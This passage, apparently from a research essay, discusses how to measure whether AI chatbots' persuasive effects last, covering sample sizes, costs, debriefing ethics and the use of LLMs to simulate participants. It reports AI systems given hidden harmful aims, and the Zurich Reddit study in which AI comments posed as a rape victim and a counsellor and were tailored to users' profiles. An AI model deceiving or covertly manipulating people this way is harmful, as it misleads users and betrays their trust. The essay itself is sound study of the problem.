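The assumed standard deviation of 15 points may be too low. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, measured belief changes in 1,035 conversations and found a standard deviation of about 22 points. Adjusting for starting ratings would reduce that somewhat, but at 22 points, detecting the 1.9-point effect would take about 2,100 people per group.

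Measuring an effect precisely takes more people than detecting it. With 980 people per group, the 95% interval around an estimate of 1.9 points would run from about 0.6 to 3.2, so the share of the initial effect that remains could be anywhere from 4% to 25%. Developers may also want to know which of two chatbots has the larger lasting effect, and that takes even more people. If the chatbots' effects differ by two points at first and both fade to a seventh of their initial size, the remaining difference is 0.3 points, and detecting it would take about 41,000 people per group.

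A survey that asks whether people object to how the chatbot treated them needs a smaller sample, because objections may persist even if the change in opinion fades. If 25% of one group and 15% of the other object, about 250 people per group are enough to detect the difference.

### What the people cost

Hackenburg and colleagues paid the people they were trying to persuade about £12 an hour. At that rate, a 20-minute session costs £4 and a five-minute follow-up costs £1.

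immediate effect: 2 × 22 × £4 = £176

delayed effect: (2 × 1,960 × £4) + (2 × 980 × £1) = £17,640

The delayed study costs about a hundred times as much, excluding staff time and the recruitment company's fees. About 44% of the money goes on first sessions with people who never come back, so it can be worth paying participants more for the follow-up. If doubling that payment to £2 raised the return rate from 50% to 69%, the rate in the political experiments, the total would fall to about £15,300. The lower dropout would also reduce the risk of bias in the results.

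Human persuaders are the main expense in a study that compares them with AI. Professional canvassers received £140 an hour, so paying them for 1,960 conversations of 14 minutes each would cost about £64,000, even if they never waited for a partner.

A deliberative poll costs far more than a follow-up survey. In 2017, South Korea's government budgeted about 4.6 billion won, roughly $4 million, for a deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. That is over $8,000 for each of the 471 citizens who took part, although the budget also covered a much larger opening survey and other work. Organizers of even a cheaper poll have to pay for travel, hotels and moderators. But one poll can serve as a standard for many chatbots, whereas each new chatbot needs its own follow-up survey.

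### Results that arrive after the model has been replaced

A one-month follow-up of a model tested on its release day could finish before the same company's next major release, but a ten-month follow-up probably couldn't. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August. That same year, xAI released Grok 4 in July, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, and Google released Gemini 3 in November.

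Researchers have struggled to keep up with new models even in studies without a follow-up. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, began testing four of the most advanced models in August 2025, with 12,988 participants. Newer models came out so soon afterwards that they ran a second experiment in November, with another 6,157 people. Jones and colleagues had to switch from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 for a later experiment because OpenAI was retiring the older model. By the time a delayed evaluation is finished, the model it tested may therefore no longer be available for further tests.

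A new model may also behave differently from the old one. Earlier research found that telling models to rely on information made them more persuasive. When Chen, Kalla and Le gave GPT-4.1 the same instruction, its persuasive effect fell from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4's barely changed.

A result that arrives too late to inform a model's release can still inform decisions that outlast that model. Developers can use it to decide whether to keep a training method, or whether to let chatbots argue for a side without disclosing that they're doing so. Regulators can use it to set rules for future products. It can also show whether a quick test, such as asking for complaints after an immediate fact-check, predicts what people say months later. If the test does, developers could rely on it before each release. If people were badly misled, the company can still contact them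 and correct the record, even after withdrawing the model.

### Correcting people promptly

Suppose researchers deliberately tell Daniel about a trial that never happened, and want to know whether he still believes in it ten months later. They ought to correct him the same day, but then they can measure only whether his belief survives the correction, not whether it would have lasted without one.

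Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists must explain any deception "as early as is feasible", preferably when people finish taking part and no later than the end of data collection. This permits a delay if the follow-up counts as part of the study. Researchers who have good reason to delay an explanation must take reasonable steps to reduce the risk of harm. US federal rules similarly allow some low-risk studies to withhold information at first, but researchers should provide it afterwards where appropriate. Neither the code nor the rules set a maximum delay, so ethics committees have to weigh what might happen in the meantime. For example, wrongly believing for a week that a medicine is dangerous may do harm, while believing in a fictitious traffic trial for that long probably won't.

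Researchers who planned to mislead people have mostly corrected them quickly. In the experiments where an AI promoted conspiracy theories, researchers corrected people within the same session. Shen and colleagues gave some of their chatbots harmful hidden aims, but they avoided extreme or illegal subjects and revealed the aims at the end of the session. They acknowledge that, because they revealed the aims so soon, they can't tell whether the changes in belief would have lasted hours, days or weeks. In the Swedish choice blindness experiments, researchers waited a week before correcting people.

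The conflict can arise even when nobody planned to deceive anyone. The AI models that Hackenburg and colleagues used varied widely in accuracy, and some were far less accurate than the human persuaders. A long follow-up after such conversations can leave participants believing false claims for months, during which they may vote or repeat the claims to friends who will never be debriefed.

To reduce the harm, researchers can use invented subjects with no practical consequences, such as the history of a fictional town, though people may care too little about them for the results to apply to politics. They can also ask people beforehand to accept that they may hear false claims and won't learn which until later. This respects people's choices but also warns them, and warnings roughly halved the effect of political chatbots in Orchinik and Rand's experiments. Whatever the design, researchers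 should send the correction to everyone on a fixed date. If they give it only at the end of the follow-up survey, participants who don't return won't receive it.

### The Zurich experiment

Studying real users covertly avoids warning them, but creates worse problems. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Users award a "delta" to comments that change their view, so the researchers could measure persuasion without revealing the study.

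Some of the accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. In one version of the experiment, another model guessed each user's age, gender, politics and other characteristics from their earlier posts so that the AI could tailor its reply. The researchers told the forum's moderators only after collecting the data, and the moderators told the users in April 2025.

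The moderators objected that nobody had consented, that the forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and that the AI had invented traumatic experiences to influence people who were discussing sensitive subjects in good faith. The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, that asking for consent would have made the test unrealistic, and that the public needed to know what such AI could do. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform people as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

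The need for realism is a serious argument, because people who sign up for a study may be more guarded than people chatting on a forum. But it doesn't explain why the AI had to claim to be a rape victim. Consent also helps with delayed evaluation, since researchers can't easily send three surveys to people who don't know they are in a study.

Users awarded a delta if a comment had changed their mind, without knowing that an AI had written it, while the later complaints were about the deception. Those who complained weren't a random sample, so their complaints don't show what share of the persuaded users objected.

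### Shorter delays, smaller follow-ups and old polls

The cheapest change is to shorten the wait. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, about 40% of the initial effect remained after a month. If the same share of a 12.9-point effect remained, researchers would need about 133 people per group. With an 80% return rate and the same rates of pay, the study would cost around £1,600, less than a tenth as much as the longer study. Researchers could also correct any false claims nine months sooner.

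A one-month result doesn't show how much of an effect will remain after ten months, because nobody yet knows whether different kinds of persuasion fade at the same rate. It would be sensible to follow a few models for a long time and most for a month, then check whether the short follow-ups rank the models in the same order as the long ones.

Following up only a random subsample saves little money, because detecting the 1.9-point effect takes 980 people per group at the follow-up however many took part originally, and the follow-up survey was the cheap part of the study. A subsample is more useful for handling people who don't respond. If 980 of the 1,960 people in a group ignore the invitation, researchers could choose 100 of them at random, offer each £20, and telephone those who still don't answer. If nearly all 100 respond, their answers can represent everyone who ignored the invitation,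 at a cost of about £2,000 per group.

Reusing old deliberative polls removes the delay. Paying £4 to each of 4,088 people, the number in *DeliberationBench*, would cost about £16,000, close to the cost of the ten-month follow-up, but researchers would have results on dozens of proposals within days. This works only while the polls remain relevant, and researchers still wouldn't know whether the chatbot's own users accepted how it treated them.

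### Using AI to predict what people would say

Simulated people cost almost nothing, never drop out and can't suffer from being misled. If a model could predict the verdict Daniel would give after ten months, researchers could test a deceptive chatbot without deceiving him.

Models are best at predicting average effects. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 to simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments with 119,330 participants. Its predictions correlated strongly with 469 real effects, including effects from studies that were unpublished when its training data ended. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlations were lower for a second set of 15 very large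 studies, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

The predicted effects were also about twice as large as the real ones, according to a commentary by the economist Steve Bickley. This doesn't matter for choosing which of several messages to test, but it can make a study far too small. A researcher who expects an effect of four points when the true effect is two will recruit only a quarter of the people they need.

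Predictions about individuals are much weaker. Shen and colleagues gave four models the transcript of each conversation and the person's starting rating, then asked them to predict the final rating. Predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46. The root-mean-square error was 20 to 22 points on a 100-point scale. Predicting the average change for everyone would have given an error of about 22 points, so the best model's error was only about a tenth lower. Adding people's personality scores and background gave little consistent improvement. The researchers checked these predictions only against ratings people gave right after the conversation.

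Giving a model more information about each person doesn't solve the problem. In *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026) built "digital twins" by prompting models with a particular person's answers to more than 500 questions. They compared the twins with the same people across 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was 0.20, and the twins' average answer to a question was about as accurate as the average from a random sample of ten people. Simulating thousands more twins wouldn't help much, because they share the same biases.

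Those biases can also differ between groups. The Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) found that simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. Bickley notes that GPT-4, by contrast, predicted the experiments' results somewhat more accurately for Republican samples. Estimating a group's views and predicting how a message will change them are different tasks, so success at one doesn't establish success at the other.

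To simulate a ten-month delay, a model would also have to predict what people hear in the meantime and how they respond each time. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested a single step of this process. The researchers asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions before and after reading Reddit comments, then had six models simulate each person. When the models were given people's real starting opinions, five of the six showed no significant overall lean in either direction. When they had to generate the starting opinions themselves, all six failed. The simulated opinions also changed more often than people's real opinions, but by smaller amounts. The researchers warn that repeated steps could move a simulation further from human behaviour, even if it starts with real opinions.

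Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tried to make simulated people more realistic. Their program keeps a network of related beliefs and updates the probability of each belief after every message. An AI judge scored its conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 65 for an ordinary simulated participant. But seeming human to another AI is a weak test of whether a simulation would predict what a particular person will believe, and this test did not cover the months after the conversations.

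A safer use of predictions is to add them to human data. *Using large language models* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes methods that use a model's predictions to make an experiment more precise without biasing its estimate of the average effect. The reduction in sample size depends on how much the predictions add to the starting ratings. If predictions made before the conversation had a correlation of 0.3 with the variation that starting ratings leave unexplained, they would remove 9% of that variance, and the experiment would need about 890 people per group instead of 980.

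None of these models has been checked against people's delayed verdicts, and checking them would require the expensive follow-ups they are meant to replace. The resulting records would also need protection. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts, partly because they contain personal data and partly because someone could use transcripts labelled with their effects to train a more persuasive AI. Records of which conversations people still approved of ten months later could help someone train a chatbot to win lasting approval, whether or not the chatbot deserved it.
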